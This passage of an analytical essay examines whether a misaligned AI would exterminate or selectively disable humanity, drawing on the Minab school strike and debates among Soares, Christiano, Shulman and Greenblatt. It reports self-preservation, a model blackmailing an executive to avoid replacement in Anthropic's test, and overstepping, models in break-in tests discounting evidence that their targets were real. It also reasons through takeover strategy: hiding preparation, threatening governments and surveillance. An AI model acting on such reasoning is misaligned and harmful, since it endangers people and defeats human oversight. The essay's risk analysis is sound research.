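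RAND's claim that extinction has to be the objective is also open to question. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that alters the Earth's environment for other reasons and causes extinction because it is indifferent to human survival. RAND is probably right about an AI that still has to hide from people, but an AI that had already won would not need to hide and could cause extinction without intending anyone's death.

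Experts' estimates of these dangers differ enormously. In the same review, two researchers call the chance that an engineered pathogen alone causes extinction extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century. Part of the gap arises because Ord also counts a permanent collapse that leaves some people alive. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reported that an October 2026 study in The Lancet named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as possible causes of human extinction by 2100. The likelihood of both "remains low," according to the summary in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told reporters that AI doomsday arguments are "sci-fi."

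### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker cannot test a means of killing billions of people at full scale before using it. Armies, by contrast, can test bombs on ranges, and Stuxnet's makers had centrifuges to practice on.

Small tests reveal little about how many people would survive an attack. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nobody survives a test on n people, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true survival rate is below 3/n. To establish that fewer than 1 in 10,000 people would survive, which could still leave up to 830,000 alive, a test would have to kill all of its 30,000 subjects. To establish that no more than 3,000 people in the world would survive, it would have to kill all of about 8.3 million. No attacker could hide a test of that size, and its results would be unreliable because people who knew what was coming would behave differently from people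 who didn't.

*Extinction Attacks* argues that an AI would have to trade the risk of preparing too little against the risk of being discovered. With too little preparation, a weapon meant to kill billions might kill hundreds of millions, but longer preparation would give people more chances to notice. If each month of preparation carried a 5 percent risk of discovery, the chance of discovery within two years would be about 71 percent.

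A failed attack could be disastrous for the AI. The essay describes one that kills 100 million people and that survivors trace back to the AI. They would probably shut it down and search every server in the world for copies. If nobody realized an AI was responsible, failure would do it much less harm, and it might be able to try again.

Selective attackers can't rehearse at full scale either, but they can usually check the damage and strike again, unless the targets are nuclear weapons. An attacker can't recall a pathogen after releasing it, or correct a change to the climate with a more careful second attempt.

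### Destroying what the attacker needs

An indiscriminate attack on humanity would also kill the people who keep AI systems running, as the research group AI Impacts argues in an essay responding to Yudkowsky's scenario of everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. People run the power plants that supply data centers, and they make and replace the parts that break. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts 5 to 7 years. After that the AI would need new ones, which come from a supply chain spread over several continents. That supply chain depends on skills that engineers learn through years of practice and mostly don't write down. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone without first learning to do all this would seriously risk killing itself.

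Electricity would be the most urgent problem. *Extinction Attacks* estimates that an AI would have to take over some jobs within hours or days, including running power plants and maintaining the grid. RAND's researchers thought that in a severe enough pandemic the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down."

The essays probably overstate how quickly an AI would run out of chips. Companies often replace GPUs because newer ones are better, while the old ones still work. If an AI had a million chips after an attack, had power for all of them, and lost 15 percent of the remaining chips each year, it would still have about 197,000 after ten years and 39,000 after twenty. That could be enough to run many copies of the AI, although it could not grow. A reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so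 misses obvious partial solutions. Stockpiling spare chips may be one of them.

Even partial damage to the AI could remove the point of attacking. In the earlier example, an attack that cut humanity's strength from 100 to 20 let the AI overtake humanity in four and a half years instead of 15. If the same attack also cut the AI's strength from 10 to 2, overtaking humanity would take 15 years again. If it wrecked the factories that the AI's growth depended on, the AI might never catch up. For example, a nuclear war that burned cities would also destroy many data centers and kill their workers.

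If the AI tried to spare the people it needs, it would have to discriminate. TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people, and it relies on thousands of other companies for machines, chemicals and parts. Suppose the AI decided to spare a million workers. Choosing them from 8.3 billion people would take about 14.5 million bits of information, roughly 10,000 times as much as the list of 100 important buildings in the earlier example. An indiscriminate weapon could not spare them even if the AI had a perfect list.

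Those million workers would also need farmers, doctors, truck drivers and people to look after their children, so the AI would have to spare many more people than it needed directly. It would have to identify them by working out who the workers depend on, and the same kind of problem makes it hard to cut off electricity without killing people. It would then have to get the survivors to keep working after most of the people they knew had died. AI Impacts thinks that persuading or forcing all the relevant workers, who live in many countries and disagree about many things, would be much harder than persuading a small chosen group.

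An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by sparing whole regions instead of individuals. That requires very little information, but no single region makes everything that chips and power stations need. Sparing whole regions also leaves their armies, governments and weapons intact.

These limits matter only to an AI that cares about the future. One with no long-term goals might not care that it would soon stop running. AI Impacts points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power. But people sometimes kill others and then themselves, so the possibility is worth taking seriously.

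### An AI with its own robots and factories

The obvious reply is that a far more capable AI would not need people. Robots could run its power stations, and its factories could build more robots and chips. It could then kill people without harming itself if it used a weapon that spared its machines, such as a disease rather than nuclear weapons. Robots could also keep searching for survivors long after the first attack.

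This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI already has robots and factories that work well enough to replace the whole supply chain, and that it got them while people could still stop it. AI Impacts argues that robots with hands as good as a person's would not be enough, since most people have such hands and still can't make a chip. The AI would have to practice. People would notice an AI running its own chip factories and power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

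However, people might notice an AI's rehearsals and not mind. Companies want robots that can run factories without people, so an AI that was good at this would look like a successful product. *Extinction Attacks* describes an AI that spends decades being as helpful as it can while people hand over more and more of the economy to it. Such an AI would not have to hide its rehearsals, because people would be paying for them.

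The AI might not have to build the robots either. RAND warned in another paper that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most are arms fixed in place that repeat a few movements. An AI that seized all of them would still not have had a workforce that could mine ore, repair a transformer and transport parts. This would change quickly if companies built large numbers of robots that can do many different jobs.

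Until then, an AI that understood its dependence on people would have a reason to keep them alive. *Extinction Attacks* suggests prolonging this dependence, for example by keeping human labor essential in the AI supply chain and connecting data centers to national grids instead of letting them generate their own power. Both measures could cost companies money, and they would do little to stop an AI that misjudged how much it needed people, or one that could disarm people and keep them working.

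## Does AI make selective targeting easier?

An AI that wanted to disarm people and keep them alive would have to find many targets and distinguish them from their surroundings. AI already helps armies do parts of this. Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect far more material than analysts can look through, and the useful facts are scattered. For example, a truck might appear in a photograph, a unit's name in an intercepted message, and the place where that unit parks in a report from last year. Software can search all of this, match the pieces and show an officer the result within minutes.

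If that works, it lowers the main cost of selective disabling, which is getting a target list right and keeping it current.

AI can greatly reduce the labor that targeting requires. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes exercises in which about 20 people in an American army corps, using AI-assisted software, could do targeting work comparable to that of a staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

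### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 as a way to sort through drone footage. As Klare describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests a weapon. Since late 2024 it has included Anthropic's model Claude, and commanders can use it to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike it can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. (The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home.)

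American forces used Maven throughout the 2026 campaign against Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By March 11 they had struck 5,500, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

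It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. The United States and Israel had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, and American planners had been collecting targets in Iran for decades. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that people choose the fixed ones in advance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be right if the software mostly selected and ranked sites that people had already put on a list. Either way, the software cut planning from hours or days to minutes.

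The pace did not disarm Iran, since about half of its launchers survived the first month. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Such a list contains only what someone has found and thinks worth hitting, so it can run out long before the targets do. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

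### How accurate missiles hit a school

On February 28, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were responsible. The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at, but American officers had misidentified it, and the error had been in their records for about a decade.

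The building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

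None of this reached the Defense Intelligence Agency's database of thousands of potential targets, where the entry for Minab still described a military site. An assigned agency is supposed to keep each entry current. The central database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, The Decoder reports, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation which found that the analyst recorded the changes in a system separate from the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry.

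The planners then ran short of time as they added hundreds of sites to the target set in the weeks before the war. The software used to develop targets carried warnings that some of the intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency." Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike from the old data, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer.

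Further checks were unlikely to catch the mistake if they relied on the same entry. Reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but Albergotti writes that they would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. A military lawyer working from the same classification would not have found the error either. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

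If five reviewers each have an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a mistake, all five will miss it only about 3 percent of the time. If they all read the same wrong entry and look at nothing else, they will all miss it every time.

A team whose job was to look for civilians might have used other evidence. But the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Nobody who specialized in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. (Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan and its headline goes further than the Bloomberg findings it summarizes.)

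### The deaths and the investigation

Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school that morning. It counts three missiles, while Bloomberg counts two. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 182, with the highest from Iranian state media, which reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths. The Airwars figure is probably the most reliable, because others can check the names.

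The cause was fairly clear within two weeks. On March 11 two sources told Reuters that the officials who prepared the strike appeared to have used outdated intelligence (Ali and Stewart, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, 2026). In May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November. The UN inquiry found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

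The delay also affects whether the military can learn from the mistake. Damage assessment normally has three stages, and analysts finished the first two within a week. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all relevant images and other intelligence. An official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace this stage. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders still ordering strikes.

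### Was AI to blame?

Officials first blamed people, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Armies made such mistakes before they had this software. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

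Bloomberg's September investigation gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that excessive reliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence, a rushed process and the staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

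These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People made the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and Maven could have based a recommendation on that entry. Before the Bloomberg report, Just Security suggested that AI might have "laundered" the old classification into the strike list by making it look like fresh analysis. Speed probably made things worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the entry had gone uncorrected for about ten years when there was no rush.

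Speed matters more for the total number of mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of an army's strikes hit the wrong target, and AI halves this rate but lets the army strike ten times as many targets. Instead of 20 mistakes in 1,000 strikes, the army would make 100 in 10,000. The campaign would kill more people by mistake even though each strike was more selective. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

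### Can AI tell what it is looking at?

Albergotti's claim that AI would have done better assumes that AI can recognize what a building is for. The published evidence on this is mixed and mostly old. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. *GEOBench-VLM* (Muhammad Sohail Danish and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models on more than 10,000 questions about satellite and aerial images. The best general-purpose model answered about 42 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, roughly twice the score expected from guessing. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are a better guide to what the military was working with a few years ago than to what AI can do now.

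Recognizing objects would not have been enough to identify the school at Minab, because a correct label such as "two-story building, walled compound" would also have fitted a barracks. The useful evidence was the playground, the new entrance and the website, and someone had to think of combining them. Working out who depends on a building or a power line is even harder. Few public tests measure whether models can do this, and such tests would be difficult to mark because even governments often don't know the answer.

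Researchers have done more work on whether models can tell a real situation from a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. Given one test and one real interaction, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the more test-like of the two 83 percent of the time. People would do so 92 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

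A model's judgment about whether its situation is real can change what it does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so something else in the model's reasoning may have affected both the belief and the choice.

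In the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models discounted evidence that their targets were real. The testers had told them that they were in a simulation, and the models had reason to believe this because most of the companies and computers that a model encounters in cybersecurity tests are not real. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 percent of them are simulated, and that a model then notices something 20 times more likely to appear if the target is real. The chance that the target is real rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent. A model that reasoned perfectly would still think it was probably in a test, but a 17 percent chance of breaking into a stranger's computers is more than enough reason to stop and ask. Careful estimation would therefore not have been enough, because the models also had to consider how much harm they would do if their best guess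 was wrong.

Commanders planning the Minab strike were in a similar position. They had a wrong official label, evidence against it that was not hard to find, and a reason to keep going. But while the models had the evidence in front of them, at Minab it apparently never reached the people who approved the strike, although they had general warnings that their data was old. An AI pursuing its own plan would have less reason to discount such evidence, because no testers would have told it that its targets were simulated.

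### Which steps get shorter

AI has done most to shorten searching, sorting and planning, the steps in the targeting chain that process information already collected. Maven can also speed up damage assessment by processing the reports, but a sensor or a person still has to observe the damage.

If checking takes as long as before, it limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. Suppose each target takes six hours of searching, sorting and planning, and four hours of fresh observation and checking. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, the total falls from ten hours to a little over four, which is only about two and a half times as fast. To make the process ten times as fast, the attacker would also have to cut the observation and checking to less than an hour.

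Armies under pressure may well approve AI-selected targets with little review. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers told the reporter Yuval Abraham that a sample check had found the system about 90 percent accurate, and that afterward they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. At that error rate, up to about 3,700 of the people marked would not have been militants. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

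Targets that can change quickly need more checking. A building takes months or years to become a school, so a single check at any time in the last several years would have caught the Minab error. At four hours per target, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 30 analysts about three weeks, and they could have done much of that work long before the war. For fixed sites, the main problem was that nobody required the check.

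A missile launcher can move within minutes, so last week's check of its location is worthless. AI helps more with targets like this, because it can watch many video feeds at once and notice a truck leaving a tunnel. But people also try to fool it. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets, not more," because the rest are camouflaged.

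### An AI with its own sensors

The best reply is that these are weaknesses of particular systems in 2026. A more capable AI with its own cameras could recheck every target just before striking. It would not need to wait for an analyst to copy a note from one database to another, and it could read every school website in Iran in a few minutes.

For fixed sites above ground, the reply is convincing. The company Planet already photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day. Since the Minab strike, Central Command and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases,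 but people chose that restriction and could remove it. If the new checks work, they would probably identify a school that has a playground and a website.

Fresh observation can still lead to the wrong conclusion. On August 29, 2021, American drone operators followed a man's car around Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that he was preparing a bombing. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to the legal website Lawfare. The man worked for an aid organization, and the containers he had been loading held water. A better AI might have looked up his employer and the addresses he visited, and more intelligence should reduce this kind of mistake.

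A more intelligent AI helps less when the information it needs can't be collected. Overhead cameras can't show how many launchers are in a sealed tunnel or which of two identical trucks is a decoy, and submarines are even harder to observe. Cameras also can't show which households will run out of insulin if the power stays off. An AI could estimate such things, perhaps very well, but it would still be guessing, and a selective attack needs to be right about them.

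An AI would also need sensors. Launching its own satellites and drones would attract attention, so it might find it easier to use the ones that armies have already connected to systems like Maven. Taking over such a system would give it the armies' databases, but it would have to check thousands of old entries before it could trust them, without the system's operators noticing.

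## Would a misaligned AI find it easier to disable people or to kill them?

Suppose an AI could check every entry in its target list and knew who depended on every power line. It could then disarm people without killing many of them, but it might not bother. Its choice would depend on how much harder it is to disarm people than to kill them, and on whether it cares if they live. Researchers who argue about AI takeover usually discuss these two questions together, which makes it hard to see where they disagree.

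### Soares: killing people is easier than watching them

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill everyone. The better-known of his two reasons is that living things contain energy and materials the AI could use. It could mine the solar system and consume life on Earth as well. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze anyway.

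Soares's other reason is that people left alive could resist. People who have just built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might be a real danger to the first. The first AI could monitor them, but they would try to get around the monitoring. Soares thinks killing them would be much easier than building a system that detects and stops every attempt.

An AI that selectively disables people by monitoring them has to keep monitoring them indefinitely. After taking away their ability to build a rival, it has to prevent them from regaining it, so it needs current knowledge of everyone who might try.

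The comparison is probably too favorable to killing, because the AI would not need to watch everyone. Training a leading model takes a large data center, so the AI could watch or seize data centers and chip factories, a much smaller task than watching 8.3 billion people. The task would grow if people learned to build powerful AI with few chips, or if good models survived on scattered servers. Soares's argument is therefore strongest when people still have capable models of their own to improve.

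### Christiano and Shulman: sparing people gets cheaper

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was the commenter who put the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99. He wanted Soares to estimate how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano himself guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the environment people need, but avoiding that damage might delay the AI by only about a month.

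Christiano argues that a very powerful AI could also protect itself from people using a tiny share of its resources. The resources needed to spare them would be "a rounding error," so even a slight preference about whether people lived would determine whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on things they hardly care about.

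He thinks weak AIs are more likely to kill because they might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. These AIs might also find it hard to make people harmless without killing them.

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a war between powerful AIs. Moving a few days faster hardly changes the total resources the AIs can eventually get, but it can decide which AI gets them. An AI in such a war might take resources that people need to live, even if it could easily have spared those people in peacetime. An AI's ability to spare people therefore depends on its lead over rival AIs as well as its lead over people. Soares replied that he does not expect long fights over resources. He suspects that they disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

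In the same discussion, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI takeover, answered Soares's point about monitoring by arguing that several superintelligent AI police per person would require few resources compared with the energy that keeps the person alive. The police would be more copies of the AI and robots that such a society used everywhere else.

This argument is convincing for an AI with an enormous economy but not for one that has only just won. A resting human body uses about 100 watts. Using the same amount of power to police each of 8.3 billion people would take 830 gigawatts, which is far less than a trillionth of the Sun's output but nearly a quarter of the electricity the world generates now. Computing power would also be short. If the world's AI capacity has tripled since January 2026, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, an AI that seized all of it would have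 the equivalent of about one H100 chip for every 180 people. One chip can run simple monitoring software for several people at once, but not several superhuman police officers for each of them.

An AI would therefore have to get through a period in which it had beaten people but did not yet have the resources to police them like this. Christiano's worry about weak AIs also applies to that period.

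### Greenblatt's estimates

In the Redwood Research notes of September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50 percent of people will die, on average over the outcomes he considers possible, and that there is about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He is not predicting that a typical takeover kills half of humanity. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent.

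His estimates for each cause are as follows.

| Cause of death | People who die, in expectation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | 25% | 5% |
| Industrial expansion afterward | About 30% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people | No figure (8% chance of many deaths) | 4% |

The rows don't add up to the totals because the same people could die in more than one way. The takeover figures also apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. If the three chances of extinction are independent, they combine to about 22 percent, close to the 25 percent he gives.

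Only the takeover row is about killing as a way to win. Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes later, when the AI no longer has opponents and its factories make the Earth uninhabitable. He thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to prevent it. He considers it about 85 percent likely that the AI would have at least a slight reason, but sees about a 20 percent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for example because the AI might be impatient or several AIs might be racing one another.

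Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill more people during a takeover because they would find it harder to be nearly certain of winning without these deaths. An AI that had won but was not fully dominant might also exterminate most people because they still posed a slight threat. Failed takeover attempts could kill many people too. The more separate rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths.

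Greenblatt also thinks that killing fewer people might help an AI, for example by keeping some of them on its side for a time. He thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to a majority of people. In a comment under Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered it to perhaps 20 percent.

### Levin's reply

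In his 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or only a tiny group survives as if in a zoo, and an 8 percent chance of something in between.

One of his reasons is that people would not stand by while an AI's factories boiled the oceans. They would either defeat it early or fight so desperately that it exterminated them to end the threat. Another is that humanity's defenses limit deaths until those defenses fail, and then deaths rise suddenly, as can happen in pandemics and genocides. A third is that few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill around half of humanity. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones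 kill everyone on board.

Levin also thinks that billions would die as a side effect only if the AI's preference for sparing people fell within a narrow range. The preference would have to be strong enough for the AI to disarm people without killing them, which is probably the harder way to win, but too weak to stop it from killing billions by accident afterward.

Levin estimates that 89 percent of people would die in a takeover, but this seems to leave out successful selective disabling, one of the outcomes in dispute. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if every case in which an AI kills less than 1 percent of people counts as a case without a takeover. Those cases make up 63 percent of his forecast, which leaves a 37 percent chance of a takeover. Extinction then contributes about 29 points to expected deaths, and the middle cases contribute about 4 if they kill half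 of people on average. Dividing the total of 33 by 37 gives 89 percent. But an AI that disarmed people and killed almost nobody would also have taken over. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points, the figure would fall to about 70 percent.

### Does capability buy discrimination?

Christiano and Greenblatt both assume that the more capable an AI is, the better it can win without killing people. If so, the AIs that kill most indiscriminately would be the weakest ones still able to win. But an AI's choice depends on its goals as well as its abilities.

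A simple model separates the two. Let K be the AI's chance of winning by killing people and D its chance of winning by disabling them. Count winning as worth 1 to the AI and losing as worth 0. Let w be the extra value it puts on people being alive after it wins. Killing is then worth K, and disabling is worth D × (1 + w), so the AI disables people if:

w > K/D − 1

The table gives made-up numbers for three AIs.

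| AI | Chance of winning by killing (K) | Chance of winning by disabling (D) | Value it must put on human survival (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely able to win | 50% | 10% | More than 4 |
| Stronger | 90% | 60% | More than 0.5 |
| Overwhelmingly strong | 99.9999% | 99.9998% | More than about 0.000001 |

The weakest AI would spare people only if it cared about their survival more than four times as much as it cared about everything else it would gain by winning. For the strongest, almost any concern for their survival would be enough. These numbers illustrate Christiano's argument. But if w is zero, meaning the AIs don't care whether people survive, all three kill them, because even the strongest has a very slightly better chance of winning that way. Soares is writing about an indifferent AI, so most of what he says is consistent with Christiano's claim that an AI would give up little by sparing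 people.

A misaligned AI could plausibly find it easier to disable people than to kill them, but not in every case. Better sensors and weapons have made some attacks far more selective, although the United States and Israel still failed to disarm Iran. An AI's abilities may also develop unevenly. One that was very good at biology and poor at robotics would find it much easier to kill people than to disable them. One that was good at taking control of computers might find it easier to disable people, at least where their weapons depended on computers.

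Carl Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), that if people built a largely automated military without noticing that hostile AIs controlled it, the takeover might consist of an order that the military didn't obey. The AIs would hardly need to look for targets because they would already control most of the weapons, but they would still have to deal with any rifles, older missiles or submarines that people operated themselves.

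The model also assumes that the AI weighs the consequences of its actions. Levin points out that when current AI models defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a disturbed or malicious persona. An AI like that might kill people even when doing so greatly harms and endangers it.

### Why a weak AI might not kill

The model leaves out two things that push weak AIs toward disabling people instead. A weak AI would probably fail to kill everyone, and the survivors might trace the attack back to it. That lowers K, and if K falls below D, the AI does better by disabling people even if it doesn't care about them. Killing people would also deprive the AI of those who run its power stations and make its chips.

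The model can also account for the loss of workers. Let v be the value to the AI of winning in a world where most people are dead. The AI now disables people if D × (1 + w) is greater than K × v. The weakest AI in the table would disable people without caring about them at all if victory without workers were worth less than a fifth as much to it as victory with them (v < 0.2). That might well be true of an AI that could not replace its chips without workers.

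For an AI with its own robots and factories, v would be close to 1. It might even be slightly above 1, since the AI could use the resources people had been using. The AI most likely to kill would therefore be one that no longer needed people but could not yet control them without killing them. Weaker AIs might prefer to wait.

Shulman notes that some AIs might act early because, if they waited, people could discover them or newer AIs with different goals could replace them. An AI that expected to lose its chance within months might attack even with poor odds, and would have little time to study its targets.

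*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a LessWrong post from March 2026 about artificial superintelligences (ASIs), agrees that a weaker AI would defeat humanity by cruder means, but disputes that a stronger one would be more merciful. It argues that a very strong AI would have no reason to keep people alive and would kill them within hours or days, while a weaker one would fight a long war and might then use the survivors as labor, much as people use animals because they can't yet make meat cheaply without them.

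The post concludes that if attempts to align AI are going to fail, it is better that they fail late. The main objection it raises is that a weak AI might attack and lose, which would warn people in time to prevent something worse. The post sets this aside by considering only AIs that win, but a government deciding what to do now can't know which kind it will face. The post is also about suffering, which can be severe even when few people die. An AI that kept billions of people alive as forced workers would cause a great deal of misery.

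### Threats, deals and surrender

An AI might disable people by threatening to kill them. In the interview, Shulman argues that an AI able to kill most of humanity would have a bargaining position like that of a nuclear superpower. If governments wanted to destroy the data centers it ran on, it could threaten to retaliate, and they would have to choose between near-certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be false. He doesn't think the threat alone would be enough for a takeover, but it could hold governments off while the AI built what it needed to survive without people.

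Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to permanently losing all power to the AI. But its leaders could not be sure that giving in would have that result, and Shulman thinks the AI could also threaten them personally.

The AI could also offer rewards. Countries that had fallen behind in AI might trade workers and land for the latest technology, especially if they feared that a rival would accept the deal first. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robots. Shulman replied that the AI would have many governments to approach and could be better at making deals than any human politician.

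As a precedent, Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. The Spaniards were too few to beat the empire alone, and the overwhelming majority of those who overthrew it were local people with grievances against it. The Spaniards later subjugated their allies too. The analogy is imperfect because the Aztecs' enemies did not know what had happened to other peoples who made such alliances, while today's governments do. Still, the conquest shows that people may do much of an attacker's work when they distrust one another more than they distrust the attacker.

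If people surrendered, an AI would have much less targeting to do. It would not need to know where their rifles were if they handed them over, but it would still have to know who could order a surrender and be obeyed.

A threat of this kind also requires the AI to be able to spare those who surrender and to convince them that it will, because people have little reason to surrender if the weapon would kill them anyway. An AI that could only kill indiscriminately could use the threat to deter an attack, but would find it harder to divide its opponents. This is another reason to doubt that an AI's ability to kill and its ability to disable people are alternatives, since each makes the other more useful.

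Shulman thinks resistance would be hopeless once governments had surrendered. American forces in Afghanistan and Vietnam could destroy any fixed position but could not suppress the insurgents. He attributes this partly to legal and ethical limits, which a misaligned AI might ignore. The AI could also watch people through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones, with enough computing power to interpret the recordings. That would fit Kalyvas's finding that armed groups get better information where they already have control. Shulman expects satellites and other sensors to find people who left their phones at home.

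### Being able to spare people and wanting to

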